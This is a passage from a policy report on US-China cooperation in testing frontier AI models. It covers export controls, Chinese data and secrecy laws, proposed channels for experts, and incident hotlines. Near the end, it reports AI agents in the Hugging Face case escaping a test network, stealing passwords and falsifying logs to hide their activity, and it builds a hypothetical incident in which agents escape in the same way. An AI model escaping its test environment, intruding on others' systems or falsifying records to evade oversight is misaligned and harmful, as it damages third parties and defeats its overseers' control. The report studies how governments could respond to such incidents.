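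Tsinghua and most of the other Chinese institutes that send people belong to the state, so their staff need at least its tolerance to keep attending, much as Chinese weapons scientists needed the defense authorities' approval in the 1990s. This can be useful, because such people are more likely to have access to decision-makers in Beijing. But Americans cannot easily tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or an official one.

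The Americans expect information to flow both ways. The former official told DefenseScoop that somebody at every meeting probably has the job of collecting information on them, and that this is fine because they want their views to reach the Chinese government. That attitude is reasonable for arguments about safety, but an engineer who knows how her company's closed model breaks into networks would have to be much more careful.

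Shanahan has noticed Chinese participants admitting for the first time that their country is behind in some areas of AI. He takes this as a sign that they now consider the risks too important to avoid the subject. The admissions may be candid, and tests by both countries suggest they are accurate. But they would also suit a government that wants Washington to relax its chip controls, and nothing said in the talks could show which motive was behind them.

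## Institutions, law and secrecy as obstacles

An American and a Chinese tester who met at one of these dialogues might agree to run the same hacking test. One would then have to send the other the tasks, and one might have to visit the other's laboratory. They would first need permission, often from officials who have never tested a model. Laws and agency mandates show who can give or refuse that permission, but they are weaker evidence of what an official would decide, because most of the rules allow exceptions.

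### Who can test, decide and negotiate

Asia Society calls the central problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the ability to test frontier models and the power to decide what happens to them belong to different people, and the negotiators often have neither.

| Body | Testing | Power to decide | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The most experience in the U.S. government | None; it makes recommendations | Could only advise |
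| U.S. nuclear laboratories | Secret tests for nuclear and radiological risks | None over a model's release | Could only advise |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Secret work on hacking | Decides which models count as "covered" | Unlikely, as an intelligence agency |
| U.S. Treasury | None | Shares control of a new testing framework | Leads the 2026 dialogue |
| State Department | None | None over models | Its normal job |
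| Chinese foreign ministry | None | None over other ministries | Its normal job |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Relies on technical bodies | Clears AI services for public use | Not its usual role |
| Chinese industry ministry | Through affiliated institutes | Industrial policy and technical standards | Not its usual role |
| Chinese security ministries | Strong on hacking, but no known frontier-model tests | Police and intelligence powers | Unlikely |
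| CnAISDA | Several members test; the network does not | None | Can represent China but not commit it |

The gap would appear as soon as the two governments tried to promise, for example, that no company would release a model able to finish the 32-step network attack that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as a test. CAISI could run the test and Bessent could sign the promise, but no U.S. agency has general power to stop a release. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory could run the test and Vice-Premier He could sign. The CAC could keep the model's online service from the Chinese public, but its clearance process is designed for services, so it might not stop a company from publishing the weights on a foreign website.

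The NSA comes closest to combining expertise with authority, at least on hacking, but it would be the hardest agency to send to the talks. If an NSA officer asked a Chinese tester how a model breaks into networks, Beijing would reasonably suspect the officer of collecting intelligence. Asia Society doesn't see the agency as a natural participant in the early rounds.

The Treasury has the opposite problem. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his department has little background in AI and his staff is small. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and emerging technology, which would be well suited to handle talks on military AI. It would be less suited to talks on the release of commercial models, because so much money depends on those decisions.

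China's CAC requires developers to complete a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public, a power no American agency has. But the CAC is mainly responsible for online content, algorithms and data, so a model could presumably pass the assessment without anyone having measured how well it attacks networks. The technical committee TC260 and China's computer emergency center have written a fuller list of dangers, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and grades risks by severity. Asia Society considers it the closest China has to an official classification of frontier risks, but Beijing has not clearly assigned any one body to apply it.

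Rank is another obstacle. Asia Society judges that the Chinese foreign ministry lacks the budget, technical staff and standing to direct the bodies that run the country's AI policy. Vice-Premier He Lifeng outranks the ministry, but he oversees finance and trade. To bind the ministries that deal with AI developers, he would need the cooperation of Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science, and Zhang Guoqing, who oversees industry. MacCarthy and Schonander report a rumor that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who also has influence over the CAC. Cai could ensure that a promise was kept, but he could not judge an American claim about a model.

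### An agency facing a network

CAISI is one office with its own budget and agreements with companies. CnAISDA is a network whose members include two Tsinghua-linked institutes, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and two bodies linked to the industry ministry. If CAISI wanted a Chinese partner to repeat a test, it would first have to work out which member to ask. The answer would come from that member alone, and another might disagree.

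Confidentiality would be even harder to ensure. A government agency can promise to keep a foreign partner's test set secret and discipline an employee who leaks it, but a network cannot discipline the staff of its member institutions. The two sides would also have different standing, because a CAISI employee speaks for a government and a Tsinghua professor does not. The American would therefore have to be more careful, and might still not get an official Chinese position.

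CAISI also knows more about American companies than CnAISDA does about Chinese ones. CnAISDA appears to have good relations with Chinese developers, but Asia Society finds no sign that the network's testers work as closely with them as CAISI's do with American developers. The network might therefore have little information to share about unreleased Chinese models, which the Americans can't download and test themselves.

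These obstacles don't prevent conversation, and experts in a network can keep talking when governments have stopped. But Asia Society says U.S. officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at international meetings they both attended. It hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few network members with more authority. For now, the American side is changing at least as quickly as the Chinese side.

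### The June 2026 executive order

Some of that change comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of designing a classified way to measure models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order never mentions CAISI. Asia Society nevertheless says the process is coordinated with CAISI, which may be true in practice.

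Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize a licensing system. A developer can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a May draft provided for 90 days of study before public release. Trump delayed signing it, partly because he feared it would hurt American companies competing with China.

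A former official told CyberScoop that intelligence agencies had needed "a lot of hand holding" from the companies when looking at models in the past. The draft reflected a belief that the agencies could now do the work themselves. If the official is right, much of the government's independent expertise outside CAISI is very new.

The order helps the dialogue in one way, because Bessent now has a formal role in both the talks and the testing framework. But he could not tell Vice-Premier He where the threshold lies, since the benchmark is secret. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration had still not published the rules for participation by September, a month after finishing them. The order also promises developers confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, so a U.S. official who knew that a model had crossed the threshold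 might need the company's consent, as well as the NSA's, to tell Beijing.

CAISI has lost influence in the meantime. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it in June to stop publishing assessments while they implemented the order. Some of their colleagues objected that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued testing internally and still published findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

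By November, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. The director it had in April left within days, and his successor left after a few months. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that the administration had asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office.

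Critics worry that the White House will soften or suppress the center's findings. Others told AP that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and money. In an expert channel, a tester with the president's attention would have more authority, which would narrow the expertise-authority gap, but Chinese officials already suspicious of CAISI's reports would have another reason to doubt them. Suppressing reports would also remove a practical benefit, because a Chinese laboratory can use a published report to repeat a test without asking anyone's permission.

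### Sending a test set abroad

The U.S. Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, require Americans to get a license before sending certain technology to China. The rules generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain, so an American tester does not need a license to discuss the public benchmark ExploitBench or to help a Chinese colleague with the free testing tool Inspect.

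A private set of hacking tasks is a more difficult case. The regulations control technology for developing "intrusion software", which covers code that evades a computer's defenses to extract data or take control. If the tasks came with worked solutions showing how to build such code, sending them to Shanghai could require a license, though sending a list of ordinary programming problems probably would not. The tester might not know whether her tasks required a license, and a cautious company lawyer would tell her not to send them until the Commerce Department had answered that question.

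The same controls exempt telling people about a software flaw so that they can fix it, and exchanging information needed to respond to a cyber incident. The incident channel therefore has a clearer legal basis than a joint test. An American company could tell a Chinese power company which flaw an escaped agent had used, but might need a license to explain in general how its model develops attacks.

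The rules also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A visiting Chinese tester could probably watch a model fail and write down the score, but if the company let her read the private code of its harness, that might count as exporting the code to China.

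### The order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the U.S. government used export control law to order the company to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from everyone. It may have had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign nationals.

The order would have stopped a Chinese tester from sending Fable any prompts. Taken literally, its ban on "foreign nationals" would also have stopped British testers. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the government had lifted the controls on Fable by mid-July but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A joint test of Mythos 5 would therefore have needed Washington's permission even if Anthropic had agreed to it.

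The order may also make companies less open about their weaknesses. Anthropic lost its product for a time because officials thought people could get around its safeguards. Another company that found a serious flaw in its safeguards would now have a commercial reason to fix it quietly and a strong reason not to describe it to a Chinese visitor.

### The Entity List

Americans need a license to send items covered by the export rules to foreign organizations on the Entity List. The requirement usually extends to items that they could otherwise send to China without a license. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, to the list in January 2025 and BAAI the same year.

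CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it, because receiving a published model is not an export. An American company would probably need a license to send Zhipu its private test set so that both could run the same tasks. The list also complicates dealings with CnAISDA. If a company gave the network an unpublished testing manual and the network passed it to all its members, BAAI would receive it too.

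The list does not forbid Americans to attend a meeting with BAAI or to share published work, but people often avoid more than the law requires. After the Commerce Department listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, American companies held back from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended because they did not know what they could say there. This uncertainty was reducing American influence over the standards, so in 2020 the department issued a rule allowing the companies to share some technology for standards work. Testers who wanted to write common rules for AI evaluations with BAAI would face the same uncertainty unless their work counted as formal standard-setting.

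### Visas and visits

A Chinese tester who wants to visit an American laboratory first needs a visa. U.S. immigration law lets officials refuse one if they have reasonable grounds to believe the applicant is coming to evade export controls, and applicants in sensitive fields can wait weeks or months for a security check. A 2020 proclamation by Trump, which Biden left in place, also bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy. It applies to student and exchange visas, so it would be more likely to affect a tester coming for a year than one coming for a two-day meeting on a business visa.

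A defense law passed in December 2024 generally bars Chinese citizens, even those with visas, from the non-public parts of the U.S. nuclear weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. The laboratories that hosted Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s therefore could not easily host Chinese AI testers today.

Congress has also limited who can invite technical experts. Since 2011, annual spending laws have barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from working bilaterally with China unless it certifies in advance that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. Asia Society mentions the office's director, Michael Kratsios, as a possible participant in the dialogue. His lawyers would have to check that rule before he planned a joint project.

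### Chinese rules on data, secrets and travel

Chinese law would also restrict the exchange. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep important data in China and to pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, its engineers would need official approval before sending their logs to the FBI, even if doing so would quickly show where the agent came from.

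Another 2021 regulation would directly affect joint hacking tests. It forbids people to share details of an unpublished software flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker. If GLM-5.2 found an unknown flaw in Chrome during a joint test, the Chinese team could tell Google but not the American testers. Companies must also report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, so American testers might worry that the Chinese government would learn of a flaw in a Chinese product before it was fixed.

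Under China's revised state secrets law, which took effect in 2024, people whose jobs give them access to secrets need approval to travel abroad, and restrictions can continue for a time after they leave those jobs. The law also protects "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if it leaked. A researcher at a state institute might have trouble proving that an unpublished test score was not a work secret. American visitors have a similar worry about the 2023 counter-espionage law, which covers documents and data relating to "national security and interests", a phrase it does not define precisely.

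These laws leave much to officials' judgment, so their effect depends on the political climate. In February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Chinese scientists have still joined international meetings since then, including the dialogue that produced the London statement in April 2026. A famous professor can probably get permission to attend a conference more easily than a junior engineer can get permission to spend a week inside an American company, though the engineer may know more about current tests.

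### Why test results are sensitive

Governments have some good reasons for controlling test results. If a model completes the 32-step attack, the transcript contains a working method for taking over a company network. The same transcript can show how the developer's harness handles memory and tools, which a competitor would like to copy. A result can also reveal a gap in defenses, for example if a model keeps succeeding against one type of firewall that American hospitals use.

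Sharing test results becomes more dangerous as they get more detailed. A rival who learns that the model finished three of ten runs knows roughly how strong it is. If the rival's engineers also learn that it usually gets stuck at step 17, they know what to work on to improve their own model. They could learn the attack itself from the full transcript.

Unfortunately, the usefulness grows in much the same way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that checking only the final result can hide an agent's serious mistakes, and that evaluators have to look at every step. His example was an agent booking a flight, but the point applies just as well to hacking.

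*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, examines whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. Its many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, who both support U.S.-China cooperation on AI safety, but the conclusion is consistent with the legal position described above. A protocol can be public, so it needs no license. It can also specify how many runs to do or how to count cheating without including any attacks.

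Hacking and biology tests would do worst by those criteria. Both governments say they fear biological misuse, and Asia Society thinks that biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the most workable early subject, because neither country wants such skills to reach third parties. It considers hacking more sensitive, given recent Chinese operations against U.S. infrastructure. But a shared interest in preventing biological misuse doesn't make the test questions safer to share, because a question that measures whether a model can help with a dangerous virus may reveal which step is hardest. Biologists could begin by discussing how to recruit volunteers and score their work, without sharing the questions.

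### Copying, spying and chips

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. These accusations make any proposal to share transcripts look suspicious, because distillation uses transcripts as training data.

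The short hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, however, produced only 350 transcripts per open-weight model, far fewer than the 16 million exchanges. But a transcript of an agent at work can be extremely long, and successful attacks are more valuable than ordinary chat. A company could reasonably let Chinese testers read such transcripts on its premises but not take copies.

Some Chinese researchers say that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it. This is true, but Asia Society notes that Washington can easily read it as a demand for American technology. Beijing sees each new agreement between U.S. agencies and AI companies as evidence that the companies are part of the American security state.

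The Nvidia affair of November 2026 made contact between the two countries' technology companies look riskier. According to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026), The New York Times reported in late October that U.S. intelligence officials suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive of gathering information for China. Huang resigned on November 12, a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China rejected the allegation, and the U.S. Justice Department said it had not determined whether the businesswoman was a spy. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think company secrets or national security information had leaked.

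Nobody has shown that the affair involved AI safety research, or that it led anyone to cancel a meeting between testers. But accusations badly damaged the nuclear laboratories' exchange in 1999, long before anyone could settle whether they were true. A company deciding whether to send an engineer to Beijing now has to consider how the trip would look in a newspaper a year later. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University names the affair and a possible return of anti-China feeling in Washington as new uncertainties for the relationship.

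The dispute over chips is older and more important to both governments. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centers abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. China's account of the summit did not mention the chip rules.

### Do safety talks help China catch up?

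Opponents of technical talks worry that China's experts will learn things that help Chinese companies build better models, and that Beijing will make its cooperation conditional on weaker chip controls. Choosing topics carefully could reduce the first risk but not the second.

Chris McGuire worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. According to Domino Theory, he thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap with the United States. He still supports talks if they stick to AI safety and Washington tightens its chip controls at the same time. He thinks a large lead would let the United States work out the AI rules it prefers and then press China to adopt them.

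Anthropic also wants tighter controls, arguing that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and spend less time on safety. Bessent has made a similar point about the talks, saying he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slower Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

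Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks this strategy would undermine the talks it is supposed to support. He says Anthropic never explains how closer work on safety would survive "sharper competitive denial". If American officials publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes, Chinese engineers will have less reason to discuss their tests candidly. Sebastian Mallaby, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety agreement. He argues that the controls haven't stopped China from building powerful AI.

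Chinese scholars mostly object to the idea that one side's lead makes both safer. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University as arguing that each country may make both less secure by seeking safety in technological advantage. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse for restrictions, including those on scientific exchange and the movement of researchers, which many of the visa and secrecy rules limit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says that talk of a race rewards the wrong behavior and increases mistrust. In the views summarized there, neither scholar makes ending chip controls a condition of technical talks.

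Events in 2026 partly support McGuire. The November chip rules did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting, where Xi still raised AI safety. But a summit is a poor test of Triolo's argument, which is about whether engineers will speak openly. There is no public evidence yet that American and Chinese government testers have met under the new dialogue, so nobody knows how the chip rules would affect such meetings.

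There is also little evidence that Washington has loosened chip controls in exchange for the talks. It approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January, four months before the two presidents agreed to the dialogue, and it tightened the rules on overseas data centers after the dialogue had begun. Washington could still make such a concession, especially if Bessent and He discuss chips and AI safety together while they renegotiate the trade truce.

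MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this by not bargaining. Each country would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Experts who only explain their methods have nothing to trade for a chip license, so this would protect the controls fairly well. But it would limit what the talks could achieve, because neither side would have to let the other test a closed model, and verification requires that access.

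## Proposed designs for a technical channel

MacCarthy and Schonander propose the most cautious of three designs for a technical channel, in which the two countries would exchange testing methods without bargaining. Xiao and Cai would go further and have experts from both countries practice together and agree on terms. A third group of researchers wants a line for reporting incidents, with technical staff at both ends. The two governments agreed in September to set up such a line but have not said who would staff it.

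Nobody has yet tried any of the three designs between Washington and Beijing, so the only evidence that they would work is the judgment of the informed people who proposed them.

| | Exchange of methods | Exercises and agreed terms | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Specialists from government agencies, with senior officials | A joint technical working group, alongside independent researchers | Duty officers with technical staff |
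| What they share | How they test models and reduce risks | Definitions, thresholds and the results of exercises | Technical facts about an incident |
| What they withhold | Working prompts, specialist knowledge and access to closed models | Probably secret test tasks and closed models | Intelligence and accusations |
| Who can act on the result | Each government, within its own system | Each government, unless leaders adopt the terms jointly | The developer, and leaders in the gravest cases |
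| How it survives a crisis | Neither side's precautions depend on it | Meetings online or in third countries | Civilian hosts and routine use |

### Exchanging methods without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander propose frequent meetings of specialists from the agencies that deal with AI. The specialists would first discuss the use of AI to attack networks, its use to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors, such as defective code, that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure.

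In what MacCarthy and Schonander call a "parallel" approach, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one country's testers can act on the other's findings without promising anything or asking for anything in return. For example, if American testers reported that a model looked harmless with 2.5 million tokens per task but dangerous with 50 million, the Chinese testers could raise their own token limit the following week.

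They see the Lima promise on nuclear weapons the same way. They think each country wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. An understanding like that is easy to reach because neither government has to do anything new, but for the same reason it may not change much.

Singer is more exact about what to hold back. He would let the two sides discuss how to organize a red team, but not the prompts they use to make a model disclose sensitive data or the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. An American tester could therefore tell her Chinese counterparts that her red team has twelve members, spends three weeks on each model and tests it again after every major update, but she could not show them the prompt that worked.

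Singer's limits are harder to apply to elicitation. Advice on improving a model's performance would help another tester, but it would also help someone who wanted to use the model to attack a network. Testers could safely share their token limits, which AISI already publishes, but probably not a training method that doubles a model's hacking score.

MacCarthy and Schonander would also have the talks cover how to make open-weight models safer, since nobody knows how to stop users from removing the developer's safeguards. But they would not let Washington press China to publish fewer models. That limit will frustrate some Americans. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes Chinese open models as riskier than American ones and cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than U.S. models.

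An exchange like this would be easy to cancel. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks, as the former U.S. diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Canceling the exchange would do limited damage, because neither side's precautions would depend on it. But after a year's break, the testers would have to start again with new models and mostly new tests.

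### Exercises, terms and thresholds

Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and ways of classifying risks. She has also recommended joint exercises, in which both teams work through the same problem together, or parallel ones, in which each team works on the problem at home and they then compare results.

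A parallel exercise could be as simple as a written scenario in which an AI agent from one country has entered a hospital network in the other. Each team would write down when it would warn the other government, whom it would call and what it would say. If one team would call within two hours and the other only after the developer had finished its investigation, they would learn of this difference without anyone being hurt or either team revealing how a model works.

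Agreeing on a capability threshold would be harder. Suppose both countries promised to treat a model as dangerous if it finished AISI's 32-step attack in at least three of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 30% would reach the threshold in about 62% of ten-run tests. Two honest teams testing that model would reach opposite verdicts about 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). The agreement would need a rule for borderline results, such as treating the model as dangerous if either team's test reached the threshold.

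Cai's condition is that Chinese testers help write the rules. The two teams could each supply half of the tasks and try them all on GLM-5.2 before using them on anything secret. That would formally meet the condition, but the Chinese team might gain more. An American team that already has GLM-5.2 would learn little about Chinese models from such a trial, while a Chinese team could learn a good deal about how Americans design tests.

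Xiao's other proposals concern conduct rather than capability. The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that neither would accept. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports more specific suggestions from two participants in the dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

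Definitions work best when they refer to something both sides can observe. In 2015, the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel considers that promise unenforceable because neither country trusts the other to judge intent. A rule such as "No AI agent may enter a hospital's network" would be easier to apply, because the hospital could at least tell whether something had entered.

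Daniel Castro argues in a China Daily article that the two countries can do joint research, incident reporting and red-team tests without having the same laws. His think tank, ITIF, summarizes the article in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025). But the participants need some protection, and Xiao wants researchers to be able to meet online or in third countries without fearing that attending will make future travel harder or harm their employers.

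She also wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Many in Washington would see that as a disguised concession on chip controls. A working group would be more useful if it could keep meeting after new restrictions, and holding some sessions online would make that easier.

### A line for incidents

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) models his proposal on the Cold War hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries set it up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. In 1971, they signed a separate agreement on using it to warn each other of nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches. Ruhl would add a similar agreement for AI, under which each country might also announce major training runs and new military AI systems.

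Advance notice of training runs would reveal much more than an accident report, since a rival could learn when a company expects its next model. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, make narrower provisional recommendations in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They propose a voluntary line between civilian agencies for accidents, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. The line would carry technical facts but no intelligence or accusations.

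Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side of the line, because it already runs a center for exchanging nuclear notifications, and that CAISI supply the technical knowledge. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead. Elmgren and Koh wrote before Bessent and Vice-Premier He took charge of the dialogue. If the State Department now ran the line, its duty officers would need a fast way to reach the Treasury, or the people negotiating with China might be the last to hear about an incident.

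Existing U.S.-China hotlines have a poor record. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, dates the presidential line to 1998 and the agreement on a defense line to 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the presidential line went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after Chinese and American aircraft collided in 2001. They say a call on the defense line requires 48 hours' notice. Kimmel writes that the Chinese military did not connect a call from the U.S. defense secretary during the spy balloon incident of 2023.

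At least one call appears to have succeeded. Ruhl says the defense line was reportedly used in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared an American attack. That call seems to have worked because China wanted the information. In 1999, China was angry with the U.S. government when it called, and it would probably be angry again if an American agent broke into a Chinese company.

Elmgren and Koh propose to have civilians run the line and use it regularly when nothing is wrong. Staff who exchange a test message every week will know that the line works and who is at the other end, though they may still be ordered not to answer. Lucy Luo of the Carnegie Endowment, who has studied whether a U.S.-China AI hotline is feasible, also argues that such a hotline should correct the faults of earlier crisis lines.

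Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would pair the telephone line with a standing dialogue modeled on the maritime consultations the two militaries have held under a 1998 agreement. Working groups that include technical officials and industry representatives would agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange information routinely and review each incident afterwards. This would take more staff than a telephone line alone, but the people answering an urgent message would already know what its terms meant.

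Xiao proposes a smaller first step, naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Governments could do that in a week, and it might be enough to handle a first incident if the contacts include someone who has run model evaluations.

### Reporting duties at home

An incident channel has little use if either government doesn't know what its own companies have done. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

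IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) describes a plan by Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, to combine a crisis line to Beijing with required safety standards, independent audits and reports of serious failures. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But a Bloomberg column reprinted by Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release in the past year. This only hints at how willing the companies would be to report accidents to the government, which is different from publishing test results.

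Elmgren and Koh agree that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start on the channel now because perfecting the domestic systems could take too long. They are right that the two governments can already choose contacts and agree on a message format. Triolo's case for building domestic reporting first matters more once the channel is open. If companies don't have to report incidents to Washington, Beijing can't tell whether a month without messages means that nothing happened or that a company didn't disclose an incident.

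### The companies' place

AI developers' engineers know the models best, but their employers could gain or lose a lot of money depending on what the two governments agree to. Kimmel wants governments to use the engineers' knowledge but keep the power to decide. Company staff could contribute as delegates, as advisers or through a separate channel between companies.

An OpenAI engineer in the American delegation could answer technical questions on the spot. But she would also help define an "incident", and her employer would have reason to prefer a definition that excluded break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic could fairly object that a competitor was speaking for the whole American industry and hearing about Chinese developers' tests. A delegate from Zhipu would also have a conflict of interest, because the company wants to be removed from the U.S. Entity List.

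Singer proposes that the U.S. government work closely with developers, partly to avoid giving away company secrets, while remembering that the companies have their own interests. Company engineers could brief officials before a meeting and stay out of the negotiation. Officials could ask two competing companies the same question and compare the answers with CAISI's own tests. This is slower, and an official may get a technical point wrong, but it makes it harder for one company to steer the talks. It helps less when the companies all want the same thing, such as a high threshold.

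Kimmel also suggests a public call for comments, like the one the U.S. government issued for its new Board of Trade with China. This would be cheap and would reach universities and small safety organizations as well. But companies would be unlikely to describe their models' weaknesses in a public comment.

With a company-to-company line, an American developer could tell a Chinese one within minutes which passwords a runaway agent had stolen. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes continuous sharing of safety information from formal incident reporting to a government. A company line would suit the first purpose but could not replace a government notice, because a company can't say whether its government ordered an attack.

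Competition law would limit what the companies could discuss. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and China's Anti-Monopoly Law has a similar ban. Warning a competitor that someone is attacking its servers should not be a problem. But if OpenAI and DeepSeek agreed to delay their next models until both had passed certain tests, customers would have to wait, and a regulator could suspect collusion even if the companies were sincere about safety. Company lawyers would probably want a written list of permitted subjects that excluded prices and release dates. They would also have to check the export rules and China's rules on software flaws.

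For most meetings, the adviser's role looks best because officials remain responsible for the outcome. But during an ongoing attack, someone from the developer may have to answer questions directly.

### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new model attacks networks. It runs several hundred agents on a practice network, and in January some of them find a way onto the internet and break into a platform in Hangzhou where Chinese developers share AI models. This scenario resembles the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, except that the victim is Chinese and the two governments have a working incident channel.

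The first agent gets into the platform at 1 p.m. in Washington, 2 a.m. in Hangzhou. Four hours later, the platform's night engineers notice hundreds of connections from American cloud servers using stolen passwords. Some of the platform's log entries contradict each other. According to VOA, the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A Chinese official who saw the same thing in Hangzhou could reasonably suspect an American intelligence service.

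The platform can trace the connections to a cloud provider, but not to the customer who rented the servers. It needs the American side to identify the customer, and the American side may not know yet. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face case shows how long identification can take. The attack took place on July 11–13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. At that speed, Washington could not have told Beijing who was responsible until more than a week after the attack began.

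Assume this company has better alarms. At hour six, an engineer sees traffic to Hangzhou coming from a test that should have no outside connection. She cuts the connection, saves the agents' transcripts and memory, and only then shuts the agents down, because shutting them down first might destroy the best evidence of what they were trying to do.

The company calls CAISI at hour seven. Officials now have to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report, and the experts' proposals would give them different answers:

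- Triolo thinks unauthorized access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger, so they should call.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Nobody has found any so far.
- Elmgren and Koh define an incident as one that endangers life or property and needs an "urgent large-scale response". The officials can't yet tell whether this one does.
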